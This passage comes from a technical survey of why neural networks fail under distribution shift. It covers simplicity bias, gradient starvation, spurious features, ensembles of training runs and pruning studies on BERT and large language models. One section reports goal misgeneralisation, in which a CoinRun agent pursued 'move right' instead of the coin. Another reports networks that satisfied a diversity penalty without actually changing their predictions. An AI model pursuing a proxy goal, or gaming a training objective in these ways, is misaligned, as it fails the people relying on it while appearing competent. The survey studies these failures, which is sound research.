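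With a million observations in the same example, the limit is practically 100%, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. The theorem also does not cover the noise-free sine example, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. Selection was still unreliable there, with cross-validation choosing the sine and cosine features over polynomial and raw inputs in only 81.3% of 300 trials. Validation on a narrow strip just outside the training interval chose them every time, but it requires some data from outside P.

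Without such data, someone has to supply an assumption. For Aguilar and colleagues, that assumption covers the input features, the scale of the labels and the class of models, all of which have to suit the process being modelled. Their example is predicting the orbital periods of planets outside the solar system from each planet's distance to its star and the star's mass. Kepler's third law makes this relation linear in logarithms. After training on planets closer to their star than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, a linear regression on logarithms had an error of 4.2% on similar planets and 3.8% on more distant ones. A neural network with the same logarithmic inputs had errors of 4.4% and 60.9%. Both models had the right inputs, but only the regression was restricted to linear relations.

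A suitable assumption can also reduce the spread between seeds. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. Its AUC was about 0.998 on images from the same hospitals, but at another hospital it averaged 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.059 over five seeds. The useful assumption was that colour differences between whole images carry little information about tumours. Converting all the images to a common set of stain colours raised the average at the other hospital to 0.984 and cut the standard deviation to 0.001. A simpler colour standardisation worked just as well, so the exact physics of the dyes was probably not essential.

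Ranking such assumptions by in-distribution error can give the wrong order. On a synthetic periodic task, features with a frequency 10% too low had a lower in-distribution error than the correct features (0.004 against 0.008) but a much higher out-of-distribution error (0.258 against 0.008). This is direct evidence, but Aguilar and colleagues designed the task for the purpose.

### When sparse rules transfer

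Aaronson and colleagues prove a positive result from a different assumption, which is that only a few features matter. Let f be the true labelling rule and h the learned one, and suppose that each depends on at most k of N available features. Let D be the VC dimension of the permitted rules on k features. If the number of training examples is at least

C · (D + k log N) / ε · log(1/(δε))

for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for every such h that fits all the training examples. Its error is at most ε on any Q that has the same joint distribution as P over the features that f or h uses. All the other features can change in any way.

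Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. Those features have the same distribution under P and Q, so the rate of disagreement is also the same. By the classical argument, the training examples make this rate small on P, and therefore on Q. The term k log N comes from not knowing in advance which features matter, and it grows slowly with N. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

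P and Q must match on the features that the learned rule uses as well as those that f uses. In the red pixel example, the true rule ignores the pixel, but a learned rule that uses it can be wrong on every new photograph. Unlike the guarantee from the Ben-David bound, this one can therefore differ between models with equal error on P. A bird classifier that uses only the bird has a guarantee for test sets with new backgrounds, as long as the birds look the same. If the classifier also uses the background, the guarantee covers only test sets with the same mixture of birds and backgrounds as in training. The theorem does not determine which of these two classifiers training will produce.

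The result also depends on what counts as a feature. In 1946, the philosopher Nelson Goodman coined "grue" to mean green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. Aaronson and colleagues prefer "green" because whether an object is grue depends on the date as well as the object. But Goodman had already argued that people who grew up with "grue" would find "green" the more complicated word. Aaronson and colleagues therefore assume that the world comes with a privileged set of features, such as the separate channels of sight and hearing. They also prove a version for rules that depend on a few linear combinations of the inputs. Rotating the coordinates makes no difference to this version, but the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

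### Goals that earn the same reward

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts an agent to take actions that earn more reward, so low reward corresponds to high loss. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward.

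When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal. Under their formal definition, the test reward must be low, and modelling the agent as pursuing some goal must explain its behaviour better than modelling it as a mechanism without a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a successful replication.

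The agent often touches the coin by accident on its way to the right, so the raw success rate is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent could have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Unlike the word-overlap results on HANS, this behaviour was consistent across random seeds. The reward was compatible with two goals, and the agent learned the same one each time. In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed colour rather than shape, although the reward favoured neither.

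A program generated each CoinRun level, so the levels were already highly varied, but this variation did not separate the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often. In the 2022 replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Levine poses a one-dimensional version of CoinRun as a mathematical problem. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate optimal play, with the coin placed at random in a fraction ε of the episodes. The problem is to find the probability that the network moves right when the coin is on the left. The answer is known for linear policies, where it depends on how the inputs encode the game, not on the initial weights.

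Suppose a policy receives two numbers as input. The first is a constant a, and the second is b when the coin is on the right and −b when it is on the left, with a and b positive. The policy multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and moves right if the sum is positive. If the coin is always on the right in training, every gradient step adds a positive multiple of (a, b) to the weights, so after enough steps they are nearly proportional to (a, b), whatever their initial values. When the coin is then on the left, the sum has the sign of a² − b², so the policy moves right if a is larger than b and goes to the coin if b is larger. Training loss is close to zero in both cases. If any training episodes have the coin on the left, always moving right no longer fits the data, and gradient descent eventually finds the policy that follows the coin.

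For networks of finite width, Levine lists the problem as open, even with two hidden units and ε = 0.

### Capability, goals and the need for a mechanism

Some people on forums about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue intended goals) conclude more broadly that training reinforces capability more reliably than it reinforces the intended goal. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps into lava loses reward whatever its goal is, so training corrects clumsy jumping in every level. An agent that heads right instead of towards the coin loses no reward as long as the coin is on the right. An agent could therefore become highly skilled and still pursue the wrong goal, and Langosco and colleagues point out that such an agent may do more harm than an incompetent one.

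This asymmetry depends on what varies during training and what changes afterwards. If the designers had moved the coin around in training and then changed gravity at deployment, the agent might have kept the right goal but lost its ability to jump. Langosco and colleagues make the related point that overly uniform training tends to produce agents that memorise sequences of actions and have no robust skills. The argument is more plausible when the regularities that the skills depend on persist after the shift but the evidence about the goal does not.

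Critics object that a claim about what training "selects for" needs a mechanism. Low loss is compatible with both goals in CoinRun, so it cannot by itself explain why the agent learned one rather than the other. Levine cites Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) when warning against assuming that an agent will adopt its training reward as its goal. The objection applies equally to anyone who expects training to produce a particular wrong goal.

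Langosco and colleagues partly accept this. They treat a varied training environment and a proxy that matches the reward in training as necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralisation. They think that whether it then occurs depends mostly on inductive bias, and they expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or provide reward more often. "Move right" fits the first description only if its features are simpler for that network with that input, which they do not measure. In the linear case, comparing a with b predicts the goal before training starts, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for the network that played CoinRun.

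## Which features training learns and which it leaves out

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Theorems and experiments on problems simpler than CoinRun show several ways this can produce a model that uses one feature and makes little or no use of another that predicts the label just as well.

### Handwritten digits and photographs of vehicles

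Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. To observe it, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset in which a network could classify every image using either of two features. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks.

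Shah and colleagues trained four kinds of image network on 50,000 such images, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digit left the outputs unrelated to the label, while replacing the photograph left the outputs, including the networks' confidence, essentially unchanged. One of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs, so they were not too hard to learn.

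Shah and colleagues measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes needs four. In one test, each input had one one-piece feature and 249 four-piece features, and any one of the 250 was enough for perfect accuracy. A network with 2,000 hidden units used only the one-piece feature. When the team removed that feature from similar data, networks learned the others and again reached 100% accuracy.

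Shah and colleagues proved that this must happen for a network with one hidden layer and a slightly simpler dataset. With d inputs, training makes the weights on the one-piece feature roughly √d times as large as those on the banded feature, and the banded feature's weights hardly move from their random starting values.

A network that used both halves of the image would also have close to zero training loss, so the loss does not force networks to fail this way, even though all four kinds do.

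The bias can even raise the error on P. In another dataset, the simple feature was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100%. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy on test data, but networks trained with it relied on it exclusively and reached between 94% and 95%, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay.

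### How an easy feature starves the others

The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, helps to explain this. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let f(x) be the network's output, and let the margin m = y · f(x) be positive when the output has the correct sign. The network gives the correct label the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss is

ℓ = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = −ln p.

Differentiating with respect to m gives −1/(1 + eᵐ), which equals −(1 − p). By the chain rule, the gradient for any parameter θ is

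∂ℓ/∂θ = −(1 − p) · y · ∂f(x)/∂θ.

The factor 1 − p scales everything that an example contributes to training, whichever feature the parameter belongs to.

| Margin | Probability of the correct label | Factor 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |

An example at margin 5 contributes about one seventy-fifth as much gradient as it did at margin 0. If the model reached that margin by using an easy feature, little gradient remains for learning the example's other features.

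Networks that start from small weights learn the easy feature first because of how those weights grow. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, analyse this for networks with one hidden layer. At the start, all margins are close to zero, so every example has a factor of about one half and the hidden units develop independently. A unit's input and output weights speed up each other's growth, so the unit grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how strongly its output correlates with the label. If one unit grows at twice the rate of another, it will be 100 times its original size when the other is only 10 times. The fastest units cluster around a few directions that depend on the data and not on the number of units, so widening the network does not remove the bias.

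A small example shows both effects together. Suppose two features always agree with the label y, but the first equals 3y and the second equals y. A linear model starts with both weights at zero and follows the gradient in very small steps. The first weight grows three times as fast as the second and multiplies a feature three times as large, so the first feature supplies nine-tenths of the margin. When the margin reaches 5, the second feature has a weight of 0.5. Without the first feature, the same amount of training would have given it a weight of 2.6. If the first feature has the opposite sign in new data, the margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4 and the model gets every case wrong.

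In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a two-class problem when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. The proof covers only two features at a time, in networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters.

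Pezeshki and colleagues also demonstrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. With the original clouds, it learned a curved boundary. When they shifted the clouds slightly, so that a straight line could just pass between them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that ran very close to the points. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual regularisers did not restore the curve, but replacing the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs did. The mechanism predicts this, because smaller outputs keep the factor 1 − p from vanishing.

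Starvation can be partial. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) also joined digits to photographs, but paired each digit with two kinds of photograph: the digit 1 with cars and cats, and another digit with trucks and dogs. The label named the object in the photograph. In training, the digit narrowed four labels to two, and the network could choose between those two by telling vehicles from animals. When Du broke the pairing in the test images, the network labelled 99% of the dogs that came with a 1 as cats. Over all cases, it gave the exact label in only 49.2% but told vehicles from animals in 96.8%. So it had learned to tell vehicles from animals, which the digits didn't reveal, but had largely neglected the differences between cars and trucks and between cats and dogs, because the digits were enough to separate those in training.

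Du then retrained only the network's last layer on images without the pairing. Accuracy rose to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network that had learned from the photographs alone. The features in the last layer apparently lacked some of the information that distinguishes a car from a truck, or held it in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

### Spurious features that the task does not need

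Starvation explains why a network neglects one feature when another already solves the training examples. This does not cover Waterbirds, where the bird's shape can solve the task alone but the background cannot, because it misleads in 5% of the training images. Simplicity bias does not fully explain the problem either, since networks also use spurious features when the core feature is just as simple. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigated why networks still use spurious features in such cases in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*.

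They made their tasks as easy as possible. The core feature determines the label in every distribution, and a linear classifier can use it. The spurious feature takes only two values and, within each class, has no connection to the core feature. Their running example is a classifier that distinguishes cows, which mostly stand on grass, from camels, which mostly stand on sand.

On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In the simplest version of the task, the shape feature is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and some of each stand on the other animal's usual background. The maximum-margin classifier then gives the background no weight, however strongly background correlates with the label. Real data have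 two properties that this version lacks.

Nagarajan and colleagues call one of them *geometric skew*. They found that the weights needed to separate a dataset by shape alone grow with the number of examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more rare, hard cases. The many cows on grass therefore include harder cases than the few cows on sand.

Suppose that the shape score is positive for cows and negative for camels. Its magnitude is at least 0.5 for animals on their usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels) and at least 5 for the few on the other background. The background score is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 2 to give the hardest animal a margin of 1, and the square of that weight is 4. A classifier with a shape weight of 0.4 and a background weight of 0.8 also gives every training animal a margin of at least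 1, but its squared weights sum to only 0.8. The background supplies 0.8 of the hardest animals' margin, and the few animals on the other background have shape scores large enough to outweigh it. At deployment, this classifier misclassifies every cow on sand whose shape score is below 2.

The general result depends on a ratio r. It compares the size of the weights needed to separate the minority by core features alone with the size needed for the whole dataset. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier lies between

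1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

With r = 0.04, the weight on the background is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers a margin by at least 1.2, so an example that had a margin of exactly 1 is misclassified. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on the weight approaches zero and the spurious feature's effect disappears.

The same reasoning applies to shifts that do not appear to involve spurious correlations. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs in a cats-and-dogs dataset blue and a minority green, independently of the label. When all the test photographs were tinted green, a ResNet lost at least 20 points of accuracy. They attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

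The other property is *statistical skew*, which arises because training stops after a finite time. In the simplest version, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 90% of examples. At the start, all examples have equal influence, so the average example pushes the shape weight by 1 and the background weight by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

After that, the animals on the wrong background have the smaller margins and hence the larger influence, so they push the background weight back. Let a and b be what shape and background contribute to the margin, which is a + b for the majority and a − b for the minority. For the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, which closely resembles the logistic loss at large margins, the two pushes on the background weight cancel when

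0.9 e^−(a + b) = 0.1 e^−(a − b),

which gives b = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. Meanwhile a keeps growing, but only like the logarithm of the training time t. The share of the background does fall towards zero, as the maximum-margin result requires, but only in proportion to 1/ln t. Halving the share that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million.

In this example, swapping the backgrounds does no harm once a exceeds 1.1, unless the background signal also becomes stronger. To test whether the effect matters for networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set from two copies of the same images, with a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. For a second training set, they duplicated the copy in which the feature agreed with the label until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry, so the two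 training sets differ only in statistical skew. When the researchers changed the strength of the feature and its correlation with the label, networks trained on the second set lost more accuracy than those trained on the first.

For linear models on these easy tasks, the theorems also show that if neither skew is present, gradient descent does not end up relying on the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks to fail in further ways on harder tasks, and they conclude that no single mechanism explains all such failures.

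### Redundant features earn no credit

Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, make a more general argument about what training on a single distribution leaves out. They call a set Φ of features a representation, and they measure its value by its cost on P:

C_P*(Φ) = the lowest expected loss on P of any linear classifier that uses the features in Φ.

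Adding features can never raise this cost, because the classifier can give the new ones a weight of zero. If adding Φ₁ to Φ₂ lowers the cost, then Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks. "Information" here means only what a linear classifier can exploit. Two representations carry *equivalent information* if neither adds anything to the other:

C_P*(Φ₁) = C_P*(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C_P*(Φ₂).

Equal losses would not be enough for this, because two features might each be wrong in 10% of cases, but in different cases. A classifier that used both could do better than one that used only one of them.

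If training is perfect, two runs may return different representations, Φ₁ and Φ₂, that both have the lowest possible loss on P. Their union contains both, so its loss can't be higher than theirs, and it can't be lower because theirs is already the minimum. All three losses are therefore equal, and any two optimal representations carry equivalent information. Joining them, or averaging the two classifiers, doesn't reduce the loss on P.

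The definition refers only to P, so the equivalence need not hold on Q. In the dataset of digits and vehicles, a representation containing only the digit, one containing only the type of vehicle, and their union can all have zero loss on P. On new data with random digits, the digit representation is useless, while the vehicle representation works as well as before. Data from P alone gives no reason to prefer either one or to keep both.

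The same reasoning applies to a single feature during training. If the other features already supply everything it offers on P, removing it leaves the training loss unchanged, even if it would be useful on Q or in combination with a different set of features. Zhang and Bottou conclude that such a feature "may not stick".

This last step is less secure than the theorem, which shows that the loss does not require a redundant feature but not that training will discard it. In the example with the features 3y and y, the weaker one kept a small weight. Zhang and Bottou rely on evidence that training tends towards sparse solutions, though they call their account of this oversimplified. They also rely on weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights. A penalty on the last layer alone would tend to keep both of two identical features, since two weights of ½ have a smaller sum of squares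 than a single weight of 1. But a deep network also needs weights in its earlier layers to compute each feature, and weight decay penalises those too.

Some evidence suggests that weight decay narrows what a network represents. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the effective rank of weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions a layer uses. In networks for images, speech and text, effective rank fell during ordinary training and fell further with stronger weight decay.

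Zhang and Bottou tested the effect on transfer by training an image network on CIFAR-10 and fitting a linear probe to classify CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. They also did the reverse.

| Measurement | No weight decay | Slight weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 features, probe on CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 29.2% |
| Trained and tested on CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 76.8% |
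| CIFAR-100 features, probe on CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 75.9% |

Weight decay improved accuracy on the original task but worsened transfer in both directions, which is direct evidence for the ranking claim. Transfer accuracy fell by 20 points in one direction and only 3 in the other, possibly because a task with 100 classes needs most of the features that are useful for 10 classes, but not the reverse.

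### Training the same network several times

If separate training runs learn different representations that are equivalent only on P, then combining them should help little on P and a good deal on other distributions. Zhang and Bottou trained several copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds. They concatenated the copies' final features and fitted linear probes for other image tasks, including iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs sorted by species. For comparison, they trained wider networks and networks made of several ResNet-50s trained together as one.

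| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained as one | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

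The third and fourth networks have the same architecture, but the separately trained one scored nearly 5 points higher on iNaturalist. The comparison is partly confounded because the jointly trained network was also worse on ImageNet. In jointly trained networks, one copy contributed almost all of the performance, so the others may have trained badly.

The wide network is a fairer comparison. With four times as many parameters, it was slightly more accurate than the four separate copies on ImageNet but 8 points less accurate on iNaturalist. Going from four copies to ten gives even stronger evidence for the component claim. The six additional copies raised accuracy by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 3.1 points on iNaturalist, so they largely contained features that hardly mattered on P but did matter on new data.

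The probe in these tests learns from labelled examples of the new task, so the tests measure what a representation contains rather than OOD robustness. Zhang and Bottou measured robustness more directly by training on tumour images from three hospitals and testing on images from another. They used no data from outside the three to tune the method. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over five runs. A classifier on the joined features of 20 runs had an accuracy of 76.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so joining runs removed most of the dependence on the seed. Joined representations can also serve as a starting point for training methods designed for robustness.

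Another experiment suggests that a network loses some of the features it learns during a single training run. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a network during one run with large steps and joined their features. On tasks with a few examples per class, the joined snapshots did about as well as five separate runs and much better than the best single snapshot. Joining the snapshots would not have helped if the last one had kept all the features of the earlier ones.

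Theory gives some support to the idea that the harm occurs late in training. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that simplicity bias can become extreme as the loss approaches zero, for data in which the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. The proof assumes that a network with four hidden units converges, which they check by experiment. They infer that networks trained to a very small loss may be harder to adapt to new tasks than the same networks halfway through training. Their experiments on digits joined to photographs support this.

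Further training can also undo the benefit of joining. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned a joined network on a new task in a single run, it performed very poorly. When they fine-tuned each copy separately before joining them, the resulting network did well.

Joining networks may help only where several features are about equally easy to learn, because only there would a new seed change which ones a network learns. This would reconcile the gains from joining with an earlier finding by Shah and colleagues, who also combined independently trained networks and found that, on their synthetic datasets, the combination still ignored every complex feature. ImageNet presumably has many features that are about equally easy to learn. When a handwritten digit is placed next to a photograph of a truck, the digit is easier to learn, so every run learns it, and joining 20 copies of the same feature would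 add nothing.

### Forcing runs to differ

Making the runs differ on purpose should therefore give better results. Yunis tried this in several ways, beginning with the digits and vehicles. After each run, he took the three most important directions in every weight matrix and barred the next run from using them. The early networks relied entirely on the digits. In later rounds, swapping the cars and trucks in the test images, without changing the digits or labels, produced an error rate of more than 60%, so these networks were using the photographs. They were also less accurate on ordinary test images, as expected with a harder feature. Muon, a recent optimiser that gives more weight to minor directions, did not produce the same change.

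The method did not carry over to a larger task. Yunis trained networks on small ImageNet pictures and fitted probes on CIFAR-100.

| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Joined networks with different random seeds | 29.8% |
| Joined networks with barred directions | 30.4% |
| Joined networks with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7% |

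The wide network again did worse than the ordinary joined ones, which confirms Zhang and Bottou's main finding in a new setting. Barring directions added almost nothing to the gain from random seeds. Yunis thinks the later networks relearned the same features in a different arrangement, because two sets of weights can be orthogonal and still compute much the same thing. The penalty in the last row compares how two networks group the same images, regardless of how their weights are arranged, and it raised the result by 6 points.

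The same penalty did not clearly help language models. Yunis trained small models on simple children's stories and measured their loss on Simple English Wikipedia. Averaging the predictions of models trained with different random seeds gave a lower loss than a single wider model, although the wider model did slightly better on new stories. He also tried five versions of the similarity penalty, rewards for disagreeing with earlier models, and extra weight on words that an earlier model had predicted wrongly or with little confidence. These gave losses between 7.65 and 7.72, mostly with uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.03, so none clearly improved on the loss of 7.68 from random seeds alone.

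Yunis found a likely reason why the penalty failed. It had made the models' internal representations dissimilar, but the gradients of their prediction loss were as similar as before. The models had apparently lowered the penalty by rearranging their representations while still predicting in the same way. This is another example of optimisation pressure on a proxy, in this case a proxy for diversity. In image networks, the penalty had changed the gradients too.

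The evidence for engineered diversity is one good result with images and one with an artificial dataset, while using different random seeds has helped in both image and language experiments. None of these results shows that the features a single run leaves out are the ones needed under a given shift.

### When simplicity helps

Many researchers think neural networks work partly because of simplicity bias. The loss alone does not explain why trained networks do well on new data from the same source, and a preference for simple rules is a leading candidate explanation. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that starvation can prevent overfitting. If the dominant feature is the same in training and at deployment, the weaker features it starves may be mostly noise that the network is better off ignoring.

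The measurements on weight decay are consistent with this. The setting that harmed transfer from CIFAR-10 also cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 itself from 8.6% to 5.1%. Yunis found that the middle layers of networks trained on true labels had lower effective rank than those of networks that had memorised random labels, so low rank tends to accompany rules that generalise.

Simplicity can also help after a shift, as it did for the linear regression on distant planets. Du tested a version of the dataset in which the digit determined the label and the photograph was only correlated with it. The networks ignored this spurious feature because the digits were easier to learn, so accuracy was still 99.2% when Du broke the correlation in the test images.

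Simplicity bias therefore does harm when the simpler feature is the one whose relation to the label changes. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features are usually the simpler ones. This is plausible for a chest tube or a field of grass, but their synthetic datasets cannot show how often it holds for real ones.

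## Which parts of a trained network matter after a shift

A network that classifies by the digit and ignores the photograph of a vehicle next to it may never have learned to recognise vehicles, or it may compute the necessary features but give them no weight. Removing, isolating or reweighting parts of the trained network can sometimes show which explanation is correct, which measuring accuracy alone cannot do. These experiments also test the component claim more directly than comparisons between whole networks.

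### Removing parts and measuring the effect

*Ablating* a component means removing its contribution while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but later layers may never have received a zero from it in training, and the network could fail for that reason alone. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over the training data, which removes only the part of the output that varies with the input.

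Write f₋c for the network f without component c. The contributions of c on the two distributions are

R_P(f₋c) − R_P(f) and R_Q(f₋c) − R_Q(f).

A positive number means that c was lowering the loss. Most experiments report accuracy instead, so a fall in accuracy takes the place of a positive number.

*Pruning* removes many components at once, leaving a *subnetwork*. This helps when several components do the same job, because a search for a small subnetwork that still works has to keep one of them.

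### The heuristic core of BERT

Copies of BERT with nearly equal accuracy on MNLI can differ widely on HANS, which tests for syntactic shortcuts. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found the same spread among pruned versions of a single copy. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and froze its weights. The network has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. They gave each head and layer a mask value between 0 (its output is replaced by its mean) and 1 (its output is kept). They then used gradient descent to adjust the masks so that the pruned network's predictions stayed close to the full network's, with a penalty that pushed a chosen share of the masks towards 0. Finally, they rounded every mask to 0 or 1.

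The search was repeated with 12 random seeds. With half the parts removed, every subnetwork stayed within 3 points of the full network on MNLI. One HANS category contains sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran". The subnetworks' accuracy on this category ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full network. The subnetwork that reached 50.2% scored only 19.5% when subject and object were swapped, compared with 86.7% for the full network. Pruning is therefore underspecified in the same way as training. With 70% of the parts removed, accuracy on MNLI was still 74% to 76%, but almost no subnetwork could handle any of the cases where the shortcuts fail.

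A possible explanation comes from research on *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later begins to generalise. On this account, the network contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the real rule, and training eventually switches from one to the other. If so, these subnetworks should share few parts, and the smallest subnetwork that matches the full network should shrink as generalisation improves.

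Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite in both respects. Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, whereas even 12 random selections of 30% of the heads would share fewer than 0.0001 heads on average. All nine were already in the subnetworks from the checkpoint just before accuracy on HANS began to rise. As accuracy rose, the smallest subnetwork that could match the full network on HANS became much larger, while the smallest that could do so on MNLI stayed about the same size.

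The paper calls these nine heads the *heuristic core*. Four of them mainly link words that occur in both sentences, which is the information that the word-overlap shortcut needs. One might expect a network without them to be more robust, but ablating them gave a different result:

| Heads removed | MNLI | HANS, subject and object swapped | HANS, "if" clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
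| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 37.6% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |
| Three core heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

Removing the head in layer 4 lowers accuracy by 0.4 points on MNLI and 41 points on the swapped sentences. Removing it together with two other early heads lowers accuracy on the swapped sentences by 83 points, more than the 76-point sum of the three separate drops. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that heads outside the core build on its outputs. This is plausible for swapped sentences, because a network has to match the two mentions of "doctor" before it can detect that the doctor has changed roles. For the "if" clauses, the joint drop was smaller than the sum, so the heads don't interact the same way on every kind of sentence.

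Single ablations support the component claim, but pruning complicates it. When ablated alone, the head in layer 4 hardly matters on P but matters a great deal on Q, as the claim predicts. The heads in layers 8 and 10 are even better examples, since removing either one lowers accuracy on MNLI and raises it on the "if" clauses. Under pruning, however, all nine heads are among the most important parts on P, because every search at both sizes kept them. The two measures probably differ because other parts of the full network can compensate for one missing head on MNLI.

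BERT learned its more robust behaviour by adding to the parts that lower training loss early, and it loses that behaviour without them. This contradicts a simple version of the component claim, which would treat those parts as useless or harmful after a shift. The findings also hold for a paraphrase task and, with some differences, for the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalise differently.

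### Removing layers from larger models

Removing parts of a network can also help. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) introduced TALE, a method that deletes whole layers from a language model without retraining it. At each step, TALE deletes the layer whose removal most improves accuracy on a validation set, stopping when no deletion helps. Across nine tasks and five families of models, the pruned models matched or beat the originals. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) then investigated when and why deletion helps.

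The first experiment used a training distribution that was known exactly. A 12-layer transformer predicted points on a line y = ax + b from examples of other points on it, with a and b between −1 and 1 in training. On that range, deleting any layer with TALE raised the error. When a and b ranged from −2 to 2, deletion lowered the mean squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. However, the network pruned for the wider range had nearly 1,500 times the error of the full network on the original range.

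The deleted layers therefore lowered the loss on P and raised it on Q, which is the clearest kind of evidence for the component claim. Deleting them was only a modest repair, since the pruned network's error on the wider range was still more than 4,000 times the full network's error on the training range.

Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned two open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion, on either mathematics or code. For all four resulting models, no deletion improved accuracy on the task of the fine-tuning. On ten tests that the paper counts as shifted, deletion raised accuracy by 1 to 8 points. Four of them, including questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, gave these results:

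| Model | Shifted test | All layers | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | MMLU | 36.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, mathematics | MMLU | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama 8B, code | College computer science | 53.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, code | College computer science | 78.0% | 81.0% |

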